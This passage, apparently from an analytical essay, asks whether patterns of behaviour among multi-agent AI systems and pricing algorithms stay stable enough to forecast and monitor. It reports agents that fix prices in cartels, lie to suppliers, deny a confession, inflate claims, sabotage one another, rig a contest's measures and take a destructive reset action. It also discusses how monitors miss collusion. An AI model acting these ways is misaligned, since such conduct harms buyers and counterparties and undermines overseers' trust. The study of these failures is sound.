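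Prices can also rise without any learning when some sellers can change them faster than others. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change prices every hour, one changed them daily and two weekly. The faster retailers responded quickly to the slower ones' price changes, and the weekly retailers charged roughly 30 percent more than the fastest one for the same products.

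An example with two sellers shows why this happens. Suppose each sells 12 units, minus 2 for every euro of its own price, plus 1 for every euro of its rival's price, and has no costs. If both set prices at the same time, both charge €4 and earn €32. Now suppose one seller can respond at once to the other's price, p. The fast seller's best response is to charge 3 + p/4. The slow seller expects its rival to add 25 cents for every extra euro it charges, so it sets a higher price. Its best price is €4.29, and the fast seller then charges €4.07. The slow seller earns €32.14 and the fast one €33.15, and buyers pay more to both.

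Neither seller threatens the other or agrees to anything. The slow seller profits because it can predict the fast one, so the regularity itself harms buyers. Brown and MacKay estimated that such differences in speed had raised average prices by about 5 percent. A mixture of different programs therefore doesn't by itself protect buyers.

### Petrol stations in Germany

It is harder to establish whether this happens in shops and at petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which could buy self-learning pricing software from about 2017. The researchers had no list of stations that had bought the software, so they treated a station as an adopter if it suddenly began to change prices more often and respond faster to rivals. Because a station might buy the software when its margins were about to change anyway,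 they used the adoption decisions of its parent brand to allow for this.

Average margins rose by about 9 percent at stations that adopted the software and had nearby competitors. There was no such rise at adopting stations without a nearby competitor, which suggests that better demand prediction alone doesn't explain the increase. In areas with two stations, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted the software but didn't rise if only one did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28 percent rise is a little over 2 cents.

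Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software, so a regulator who tested the market for the first six months would have missed the increase. The delay is consistent with programs slowly learning to avoid price cuts, though owners may also have adjusted the settings as they gained experience. Assad and colleagues could see only how prices moved, so they couldn't tell whether two neighbours had bought the same software, or whether margins would have risen as much with two unrelated programs.

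### Language models as sellers

Slow learning is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into a market like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, even though their prompts didn't suggest cooperating with the rival. Prompt wording mattered, as it did for committees and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents charged more when told not to undermine profitability than when told that lower prices usually bring more sales.

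The agents in Anthropic's pricing game, which all had the same costs, were even faster. They played a *Bertrand game*, the textbook model in which buyers go to the cheapest seller. With identical products, competition should push the price down to the sellers' costs. When the agents had a private channel, one of them pointed out in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margins, and by round 3 they had agreed on minimum prices.

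Without the channel, they matched each other's listed prices to the penny. Matching can work as well as an agreement if it is quick. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for a product and share 90 buyers at a price of 15, so that each earns 150 per round. One seller cuts its price to 14, gets all the buyers and earns 360 for one round. Then the others match, and each seller earns 120 per round. The first seller gained 210 from the cut but loses 30 in every later round, so the gain is gone after seven of those rounds. If the others match before any buyer has moved, the seller gains nothing from the cut.

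In such a market, the next price will probably be the same as the current listed price, so monitoring for erratic prices would suggest that the market is healthy. But the agents in these games ran on the same or similar models, so the games don't show how quickly sellers from different developers would reach the same price.

### A decade of bots undoing each other's edits

Wikipedia's bots are simple programs that fix links, spelling and vandalism. Volunteers write them independently, and no central body coordinates their edits. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted how often bots on 13 language editions *reverted* other bots, or restored an earlier version of a page, up to 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times in ten years, while the average human reverted other humans about three times. The bots often reverted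 each other back, sometimes over years.

Bots on the German Wikipedia undid other bots' edits an average of 24 times each, compared with 185 on the Portuguese edition, although much of that gap came from differences in how many edits the bots made. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even simple programs designed to help can end up in long, pointless and unplanned conflicts.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017) disputed this in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They repeated the counts, then used the notes that bots attach to their edits and the discussions among the bots' developers to examine what the bots had been doing. They found that most of the reverts were routine maintenance. For example, when editors rename an article, a bot updates the pages that forward readers to it. If the editors later change the name back, another bot updates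 those pages again. The log then records this as one bot undoing another's work, although both did their jobs.

Real conflicts were rare, and bot authors generally noticed and fixed them. The interpretation was therefore mostly wrong, although the counts were correct. A pattern in a log can be regular enough to forecast from and still mislead readers about whether anything has gone wrong.

The pattern also ended in 2013, when Wikipedia moved the links between different language versions of an article to a central database. Many of the reverts had concerned these links, which bots no longer had to keep consistent on each edition separately. A forecast based on the previous ten years would have been no use for predicting that kind of revert after the change.

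### Agents from several developers in one place

Language-model agents have shared platforms for a much shorter time. The longest-running example is probably the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest. It began with four agents working two hours a day and grew in just over a year to 27 agents working eight hours a day. The agents come from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They share a chat and a series of goals that each last one to three weeks. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes what Kozobarich saw there as an outside observer.

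One of the agents' recurring habits as a group was to add more and more procedure to a task. When they got access to a tool for hiring humans, they planned a scavenger hunt, which within five minutes had grown to include time capsules, environmental sensors and an activation across 24 time zones. The hunt then collapsed. During a later fundraiser, the agents again put more effort into verification protocols than into reaching donors. In a separate experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, AI agents expanded a constitution from 200 words to almost 10,000.

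The agents also tended to treat agreement as evidence. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the public chat that it was one of them, then denied having done so. Another agent produced timestamped logs, but some agents still began to doubt the record, and the one that had first spotted the confession apologised. Agents could also exaggerate claims as they repeated them. After the charity Heifer International politely turned down a tool they had built, the agents recorded the reply as a sign that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer used it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

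Someone who had read about the scavenger hunt could reasonably have guessed that the fundraiser would fill up with procedure, but this judgement is based on striking cases. Kozobarich doesn't report how many projects went well, and calls the Village a field site rather than a controlled experiment. The agents, their number and their goals kept changing, so no one can say how much the mixture of developers contributed. Hall's result suggests that the growth of procedure, at least, doesn't depend on the Village's particular mixture.

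*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examined a smaller group more closely. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to mislead or break six agents that had their own email accounts, memory and computers. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, with a separate chat server for each model. The researchers documented at least ten significant security breaches, and unsafe practices spread from agent to agent.

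In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its whole email setup and lost access to its own mail. In another case, an agent told to check the inbox and reply when appropriate answered the same messages repeatedly, because nobody had specified when to stop.

Shapira and colleagues explain that they aimed to show such failures are possible, which takes only one example of each, and didn't try to estimate how often they happen. Humans also initiated most of the agents' actions. The study is useful for identifying failures to look for, but it provides no rates for forecasting the next two weeks.

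### Warnings found afterwards

Financial markets have the longest records, so they should offer the best chance of predicting when a rare event will happen. In 2011, the economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara proposed VPIN, a measure of how one-sided trading has become, and reported that it had reached historic highs before the flash crash.

Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN and found that it peaked after the crash. In a reply with the same main title, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) objected that the critics had tested a method that Easley and his colleagues didn't recommend. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, argue that the way VPIN is calculated makes it rise with trading volume and price swings. Once they accounted for current volume and swings, VPIN didn't improve forecasts of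 future swings. Whoever is right, VPIN is hard to use as a warning because its peak can fall before or after a crash depending on the method of calculation.

Yueshen's price gaps are another possible warning sign. He suggests they could give three to ten minutes' warning, but he and Menkveld found them by studying a crash that had already happened. Henrichs and colleagues likewise averaged the widening gap between buyers' and sellers' prices only over occasions when an event followed. To use either sign as an alarm, an observer also needs to know how often it appears when no event follows. If a large crash comes once in ten years, an alarm that catches 90 percent of crashes and goes off on only 5 percent of ordinary trading days will produce about 126 false alarms for each crash.

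Even the steadier patterns in small crashes can fail on the days that matter most. In 2014, the busiest day for the 100 stocks had 33 events. On 28 January 2021 there were 492, a third of that year's total, and 444 of them were in American Airlines shares. This happened during a *short squeeze*, when investors who had bet on falling prices had to buy shares quickly to limit their losses. The events probably looked much like those on other days, but there was no reason, based on earlier years, to expect so many that day.

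## Do regularities survive a change of model?

The rise in margins at German petrol stations took about a year to appear, and developers replace language models faster than that. Anthropic went from version 4.6 of its Claude Opus model to version 5.5 between February and September 2026, with three versions in between. Different systems then work in the same market or codebase, so a pattern measured in spring may describe models that few people still use in autumn.

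### Three agents and one program

Anthropic compared several model versions in an experiment where three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program in different languages. All three copies could change the machine that held the original program. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

With every model, the copies soon began to sabotage each other, and the sabotage became more aggressive and harder to trace. How the conflict ended depended on the model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, or were still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, a later model, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce that all three copies accepted. In other episodes, all but one of the agents gave up.

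The 98 percent rate for Mythos 5 represents about 118 of 120 episodes, which puts the true rate between 94 and almost 100 percent. But this range applies only to further episodes with Mythos 5. Measuring Opus 4.6 just as carefully would have given a forecaster a precise rate that was badly wrong for Mythos 5. A forecast of the opening moves would have carried over to Mythos 5 much better than a forecast of the ending.

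A truce also isn't always what the users wanted. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program perform best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the task their users had set.

All three agents in each episode ran on the same model, and only their instructions conflicted, so the results apply to mixed groups only by inference. A mixed group could behave more like its least cooperative member than like the average, because a truce needs everyone's agreement. Suppose each agent decides independently, and that an agent on the new model agrees to a truce 99.3 percent of the time and one on the old model 30 percent. Three new agents would then reach a truce 98 percent of the time, three old ones 3 percent, and two new agents with one old one 30 percent. Upgrading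 two of the three systems would therefore achieve much less than upgrading all of them. Real agents don't decide independently, since one agent's apology may persuade another to stop, so a forecaster would also have to measure how the agents influence each other.

### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. It used five models and three ways of organising the work: agents formed their own teams, followed a list of roles or took orders from a chief executive. The results depended heavily on the model and little on how the work was organised.

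Agents proposed changes to the shared code through *pull requests*, which take effect only when someone merges them into the main version. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents 980, but they closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steep for these two models.

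Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because their agents rarely worked on the same files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score, which is the average fraction of an agent's files that other agents wrote, weighted by the agent's own share of each file. An agent that wrote 90 percent of one file and 20 percent of another would score (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.23. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a fairly high code-sharing score.

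Opus 4.8's agents were mostly avoiding each other, though anyone who tracked only the merge rate would have thought they had learned to cooperate. The quality of the games changed less from model to model than the way the agents worked. All five models produced bad games, with confusing controls and a pace that people couldn't follow.

A pattern can also hold for several models and then fail for one. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held private facts that should have been enough to show which was right. Most models' groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36 percent of 400 episodes, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Without that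 result, the mistake could reasonably have been taken for a general law of discussion, since groups of people make it too.

### Rival vending machines

All these comparisons used one developer's models. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, models from different developers compete, and the company has repeated the test with many newly released models.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo test on which the Arena is based. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email, stocking the machine and setting prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and customers may demand refunds. Its score is its bank balance at the end. A model that fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row has to stop.

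In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, so each model's sales depend heavily on its rivals' prices.

Scores from the solo test don't reliably predict who will win. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned an average of $7,524 alone, much less than Opus 4.7's $10,937. But it beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena, and did so with honest tactics, according to Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*. The solo scores were a better guide to the next comparison, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

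| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. The other two models swapped places, but the gap between them was small.

Whether a model would collude was even harder to predict from its predecessors. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than the models before it. Opus 5 suggested or joined a cartel in each of its six games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

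A model that doesn't collude may still lie. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories when it negotiated with suppliers. Andon Labs had found no deception by Opus 4.8, although that model fixed prices. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 had quoted real prices and GPT-6 Astra had never lied, but GPT-6 Sol then lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. A forecaster who expected GPT models to be honest would have been wrong about GPT-6 Sol, even though it is from the same generation as GPT-6 Astra.

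The number of cartels in the Arena also depends on the combination of models playing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 always refused. If another GPT-5.5 had replaced Fable 5, there might have been no cartels, even though Opus 4.8 would have been just as willing to join one.

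With small samples, it is easy to see a change in behaviour where there is none. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 10 percent of the time. Opus 5's six games had cartels and Opus 5.5's four did not. That difference is much harder to attribute to chance, although different rivals could have contributed to it.

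### Leaving out part of the training

Changes in training may explain some of these reversals. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson writes that Anthropic traced Claude's lying and forming cartels to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. He says the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 no longer lied but still fixed prices, though less often than before. In one case, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent after agreeing with rivals to do so, and later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly".

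Opus 4.8 was also much easier to cheat. It sent fraudulent wholesalers roughly thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. One would expect this from a model with less training against hostile agents, but two releases usually differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from the missing training. To measure that, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in whether they received this training.

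If the explanation is right, someone who knows what changed in training could sometimes predict which way behaviour will change. Anderson gives another example, in which OpenAI agents secretly coordinated during a security test. OpenAI believes that training them to work under another agent's direction had made them more willing to defer to other agents. But a competitor or regulator usually can't see how a model was trained, and would have to test the new model instead.

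Even knowing the version of a model may not be enough to predict how it will compete, because its owner could change its behavior by adjusting a setting. Opus 4.8 did much better on the solo test when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". At "Max", it wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. The researchers suspect that this made it forget more.

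Models can also behave alike for different reasons. Opus 4.8 seemed to turn down a cartel because of the risk of punishment, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited ethics. Their refusal rates might be similar in a market with a strict regulator but differ widely in one where nobody checks. To find out, a tester would have to vary the chance of punishment and compare the refusal rates.

### One law with new numbers

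These reversals support the view that regularities hold only for particular model versions. The larger models' higher overload rates in Mori and Johnson's runs also fit this view.

The form of a law may also persist while its parameters change. De Marzo and colleagues described nine of their ten models with one curve and a different majority force for each. El and colleagues used the same formula for small models and for a mixed group of recent ones, with new couplings each time. If such formulas also work for future models, a forecaster only has to measure the parameters again.

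Sudden changes in outcomes are compatible with this second view. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, a group of 100 agents stays evenly split when the majority force is 0.9, but about 75 of them end up on one side when it is 1.1. The formula is the same and only the majority force has risen slightly, but an observer who saw only the final split might conclude that the new model followed a different law. The change from sabotage to truces could have a similar cause, but Anthropic's counts of endings aren't enough to tell.

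In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Here the models did seem to differ mainly in one number, which was how much their accuracy fell as the scout lied more often. The Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models also did better than older ones in all four scenarios Anthropic tried, so their order carried over from one task to another.

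But the form of a rule can differ between models too, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went against small majorities, and the two models for which Pokharel and Dantu's anchors didn't help. A formula with enough adjustable numbers can also fit many models without predicting the next one. De Marzo and colleagues and El and colleagues fitted their formulas to data from each model, so their results show that one formula can describe several models. Forecasting how a new model's groups will behave is harder.

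The best score on the solo vending test has risen by about $822 a month across releases, and a straight line accounts for 95 percent of the variation. Andon Labs fitted the line only to models that set a record, so it had to slope upward. But Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7. The line can help predict the next record, but it is a poor guide to how much the next model will earn, and it doesn't cover competition between models.

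Testing each new model would take far fewer queries if the form of the response function persisted. Suppose a tester shows an agent that 60 of 100 others have chosen option A, repeats the query 200 times and gets A in 69 percent of the answers. De Marzo and colleagues' formula then gives a majority force of about 2, with a standard error of 0.4, so the force is probably above the threshold of 1. If the form may have changed, the tester has to measure the whole response function again, which took Baumann and Starnini about two million queries for each post.

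### A test on the next release

Researchers could test the second view by publishing a formula, along with a list of the measurements it needs, before a new model comes out. When the model appeared, they would make those measurements on single agents, forecast how often groups would reach each outcome, and then run the groups to check the forecast.

To interpret the result, they would also need a forecast that used the old model's numbers and one from a flexible formula fitted to some of the new groups. If the old numbers worked as well as the new ones, the whole regularity would have survived. If the old numbers failed but the original formula with new numbers came close to the flexible one, only the numbers would have changed. If the flexible formula did much better, that would be evidence that the law had a new form. But if the flexible formula didn't also beat a forecast that ignored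 interaction, there would be little sign of a law.

Testing a formula on one new model isn't enough. A formula that fails for 40 percent of new models would still pass five tests in a row about 8 percent of the time. The models should also come from several developers, since models from one developer may share much of their training.

In a real market, owners upgrade their systems at different times. Three competitors, each using either its old or its new version, can form eight combinations. Testing only the all-old and all-new groups would miss the other six, including any in which one old system prevents a truce or one new system starts a cartel.

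Developers publish little evidence of this kind. Anderson notes that the only multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, are the Arena and some basic tests for Opus 5.

Cost is one obstacle. A solo year costs $104 in fees for GPT-6 Sol, $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $476 for Opus 5.5. If fees for a year in the Arena are the same as for a solo year, one game among the three costs $1,390. To reliably detect a rise in the cartel rate from 33 to 75 percent, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, researchers would need about 25 games per combination, which would cost roughly $35,000. At similar prices, all eight combinations would cost about $280,000. A simulated queue or channel would be much cheaper, but it wouldn't show whether the models lie to suppliers or form cartels.

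## Can monitoring rely on stable regularities?

Testing every combination of old and new models before use would be slow and expensive, so operators will often have to monitor the systems while they run. What they notice will depend on how they monitor them, as the two booksellers' prices show.

A *baseline alarm* sounds when a measurement leaves its usual range, which assumes that past measurements show what is normal. An alarm set on the daily price change after the first two weeks would have stayed silent as the price rose to $23.7 million, because a daily rise of 27 percent was within the usual range.

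*Forecast monitoring* compares events with a fitted model's predictions and assumes that the model's law still holds. A model using Eisen's two multipliers would have predicted the prices almost exactly until April 18. The first alarm would have come on April 19, after somebody fixed the problem and the price collapsed.

A *hard limit* works whatever is causing the problem. A $500 cap on bordeebook would have stopped the price climb within two weeks, even if nobody had known either seller's pricing rule. Whoever set the cap would only have needed a rough idea of what a textbook is worth.

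### How many rounds an alarm needs

Three systems that each request a single unit with probability 1/3 overload it in 25.9 percent of rounds. Suppose an operator wants to notice if this rate rises to 40 percent. Overloads also vary by chance, so the operator has to decide how many false alarms to accept (say, 5 percent of the times the alarm checks) and how often the alarm should catch a real rise (say, 90 percent). If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the number of rounds needed for each check is

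n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

A normal distribution exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5 percent of the time, and by more than 1.282 standard deviations 10 percent of the time. At these rates, the numerator is 1.349 and the difference is 0.141, so n is about 92 rounds. The operator would expect 24 overloads in 92 rounds at the old rate and 37 at the new one, and would set the alarm to sound at 31 overloads. A rise to only 30 percent would take about 1,000 rounds to detect.

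Devices that decide ten times a second finish a 92-round check in about nine seconds and complete about 9,400 checks a day. A 5 percent false-alarm rate would therefore produce about 470 false alarms a day. A stricter test that gives a false alarm only once a day needs about 230 rounds per check, which still takes only 23 seconds.

Sellers that reprice once a day take three months to complete 92 rounds. A new version of Opus comes out every seven or eight weeks, so a competitor could easily have changed its model before the alarm finished its first check.

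The formula also requires rounds to be independent. Agents that remember recent rounds may produce overloads in streaks, and overloads in one streak provide less information than the same number spread out. If the correlation between successive rounds is r, and it shrinks by a factor of r with each further round, the operator needs (1 + r)/(1 − r) times as many rounds. A correlation of 0.5 triples the number to 276, and a correlation of 0.9 raises it to about 1,750. An operator who ignored a correlation of 0.5 and left the alarm at 31 overloads in 92 rounds would get false alarms in about 17 percent of checks.

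### Choosing what to measure

More data won't help if the alarm tracks the wrong quantity. In the two-route game, the average load stayed steady while the peaks overloaded the route. When Johnson's devices had only one unit to share, overloads occurred in 91.5 percent of rounds, so an alarm calibrated on those rounds would have treated them as normal and not gone off. Updating the baseline every week can make this worse by hiding a gradual rise. If overloads rose by one percentage point a week, the rate would go from 26 to 78 percent in a year, but each week would look much like the one before.

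Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI systems into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, systems with the same goal fail to work together. In *conflict*, systems with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, systems cooperate when they are supposed to compete. An alarm for overloads or erratic prices may catch miscoordination and conflict, but it may miss collusion, which can make a market look calmer than usual.

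Monitoring each system separately can also miss failures of the group. For example, four agents might share two units, with each agent requesting one unit in half the rounds. If they stop acting independently and start making their requests in the same rounds, overloads become more common, but each agent's log still shows requests in half the rounds.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with two groups of customer service agents. The first resolves 84 percent of cases alone and passes on the rest. The second resolves 69 percent, sends 24 percent to a manager and returns 7 percent to the first group. Both groups' rates match their baselines, so the teams that monitor them report normal operations. A team that reads only one group's log can't tell whether the same customers keep going back and forth.

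For payments made by AI agents, *How are AI agents used?* (2026) proposes tracking the agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated they are in particular markets or periods, and how closely their actions are correlated. Tracking the correlation would reveal the change in the four-agent example. The paper does not specify how much concentration is dangerous, which an operator needs to know before setting an alarm.

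### Warnings before a tipping point

A baseline alarm detects a change that has already begun to affect outcomes. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for earlier signs, while a system still seems stable. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) compares the system to a ball in a well. As a tipping point approaches, the well becomes flatter, so the ball rolls back more slowly after each knock and wanders further. Scientists call the slower return *critical slowing down*.

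Let λ be the rate at which disturbances die out, written as a negative number that rises to zero at the tipping point. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the autocorrelation, or the correlation between states a time τ apart, as e^(λτ). It gives the variance as σ²/(−2λ), where σ is the strength of the random disturbances. If λ goes from −1 to −0.1, the autocorrelation over one unit of time rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance increases tenfold.

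Competing systems that act in rounds can show the opposite pattern in autocorrelation. Near the balance in the two-route game, each round multiplies a small imbalance by 1 − ab(1 − b), where a is the strength of the crowd's reaction and b is the balanced share of users on route 1. This multiplier is also the autocorrelation from one round to the next. For b = 0.7, where the balance becomes unstable at a = 9.5, the figures are:

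| Strength of reaction, a | Autocorrelation | Variance (random knocks = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 1.0 |
| 8 | −0.68 | 1.9 |
| 9 | −0.89 | 4.8 |
| 9.4 | −0.97 | 19 |

The autocorrelation keeps falling until the threshold is reached, because the crowd overshoots more and more. An observer who had learned from lakes or fisheries that rising autocorrelation signals danger would conclude that this crowd was becoming safer. Variance is a better sign here, though it dips at first and rises mostly near the threshold. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, warn that a sign of danger in one system can be a sign of safety in another, so the observer has to understand the mechanism first.

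Some systems shift suddenly without first recovering more slowly from disturbances. Slower recovery also isn't always followed by a sudden shift. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes a case in which a changing condition makes the potential well around a stable state narrower and steeper. Variance and autocorrelation then fall, even though a random disturbance has become more likely to push the system out of the well. A large shock can also overturn a system that is far from a tipping point, and there may be nothing to detect beforehand.

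An observer may also record the wrong combination of variables. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable fluctuations in other directions can mask the growing ones. For example, if an observer's measurements also include unrelated fluctuations with a variance of 50, the increase from 1.9 to 4.8 in the table becomes an increase from 51.9 to 54.8. According to the paper, a lack of warning signs isn't evidence that a system is far from a tipping point.

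A result from honey bee colonies is a further reason for caution. Sensors can track a hive's temperature, but *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that this slowing down did not usefully predict colony collapse.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, looked for slowing down in communities that each started with 25 GPT-4o agents. Each agent needed about one unit of resources a day to survive, and earned resources by working in one of three factories, which divided their output equally among their workers. If the agents had spread out evenly, the factories would have produced only about 17 units a day, so agents had to draw on savings, find better workplaces, or take resources from others.

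The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken particular values in the agents. They then estimated the population at which a community was stable and the lower level below which it tended to collapse. The gap between the two was 19 agents in ordinary communities, 5.4 when the prompts weakened benevolence, and 11.2 when they weakened the desire for power. Weakening tradition widened the gap to 21.4.

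The autocorrelations agreed with these estimates. They were 0.985 in ordinary communities, 0.993 and 0.989 in the two fragile kinds, and 0.958 in the sturdier kind. This is some evidence that slowing down occurs in groups of language-model agents, but Zhang and colleagues compared different communities and didn't test whether an alarm could have warned of a collapse during a run. With 100 days of data from one community, an autocorrelation near 0.985 has a standard error of roughly 0.017, about twice the difference between the ordinary communities and the most fragile ones.

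*World Model Science* (2026) looked for a critical point in a different process, the spread of errors through an agent's picture of a long task. In 22 experiments, errors spread further as stress increased, but there was no sharp or universal threshold, and natural stress had limited predictive power, so operators can't yet count on a general warning sign for AI agents.

### Limits that need no forecast

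Stock exchanges have for decades used *circuit breakers*, hard limits that stop trading when prices fall too far. In the United States, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops it again, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day.

A *price band* blocks trades in a share if the price is too far from its recent average. For most large US companies, the band extends 5 percent above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Regulators introduced these bands after the 2010 flash crash, when some shares traded for a cent. The bands make trades at such prices impossible during a sudden fall, whichever programs are involved, but they don't prevent mini flash crashes of around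 1 percent.

It is harder to tell whether pauses calm a market. In the 2010 crash, prices began to recover soon after a five-second pause in futures trading. In March 2020, the 7 percent circuit breaker stopped US trading four times in eight trading days, and the S&P 500 never fell 13 percent in a day, which would have triggered another pause. Both cases suggest that pauses help, but nobody knows how prices would have moved without them.

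A badly chosen trading limit can make a fall in prices worse. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt in stock trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. Prices reached both limits on the first day and again on the fourth day, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the system. One explanation is that traders rushed to sell before the market closed, which pushed prices towards the limit. The two limits were also so close together that a small further fall was enough to end the day's trading.

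Separate limits can also interact. On 24 August 2015, US price bands and related rules caused 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds. Halts in individual shares made it harder to value the funds that held them. During the 2010 crash, many firms' own programs stopped automatically, which protected each firm but left the market with few real offers. Similarly, a hospital device that shuts itself off when the channel is busy may protect the channel but leave the patient unmonitored.

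Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar limits for AI systems in safety-critical areas. If behaviour leaves a set range, the systems would have to pause or return to earlier strategies. Regulators might also limit how many agents interact and how much or how often they learn.

The two-route game gives some support for limiting how fast users learn. At a learning rate of 1 percent, any crowd of fewer than about 800 users keeps a below 8, and the balance is then stable for every value of b. But this result holds only if users learn as the model assumes. A controller that admits at most two devices to a two-device channel prevents overload however the devices learn, though it doesn't ensure that the most urgent alert gets through.

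### When people act on a pattern

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when authorities rely on them for control. The following year, the economist Robert Lucas explained one way this happens. People's decisions depend partly on the policy they expect, so a relation measured under one policy may not hold under another.

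The same can happen with language-model agents, because a new rule changes what they see. In one of Magistrali and Shani's tests, agents handling security alerts could see each other's decisions but not the reasons for them. Attackers raised the honest agents' dismissal rate by an average of 21 percentage points. When the honest agents could also read each other's one-sentence reasons, the rate fell by 2 points instead. An operator who added visible reasons as a safeguard but kept forecasting from the old logs would have predicted a rise that didn't happen. That error would have been harmless, but a different change could make an attack more effective than the operator forecast.

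Goodhart's problem can arise without any attempt to mislead. If an operator judges three systems only by how rarely they overload a single unit, they can all improve their scores by requesting the unit less often. The unit then sits idle more, so a low overload rate is no longer evidence that the systems are sharing it well.

Lucas's argument is easier to address when the agents are language models rather than people. Before introducing a rule, an experimenter can put it in the prompt and measure the response function again. This works well if the agents have no memory and their weights stay fixed. It is less reliable if they learn over many rounds under the rule, or if their owners rewrite their instructions in response to it.

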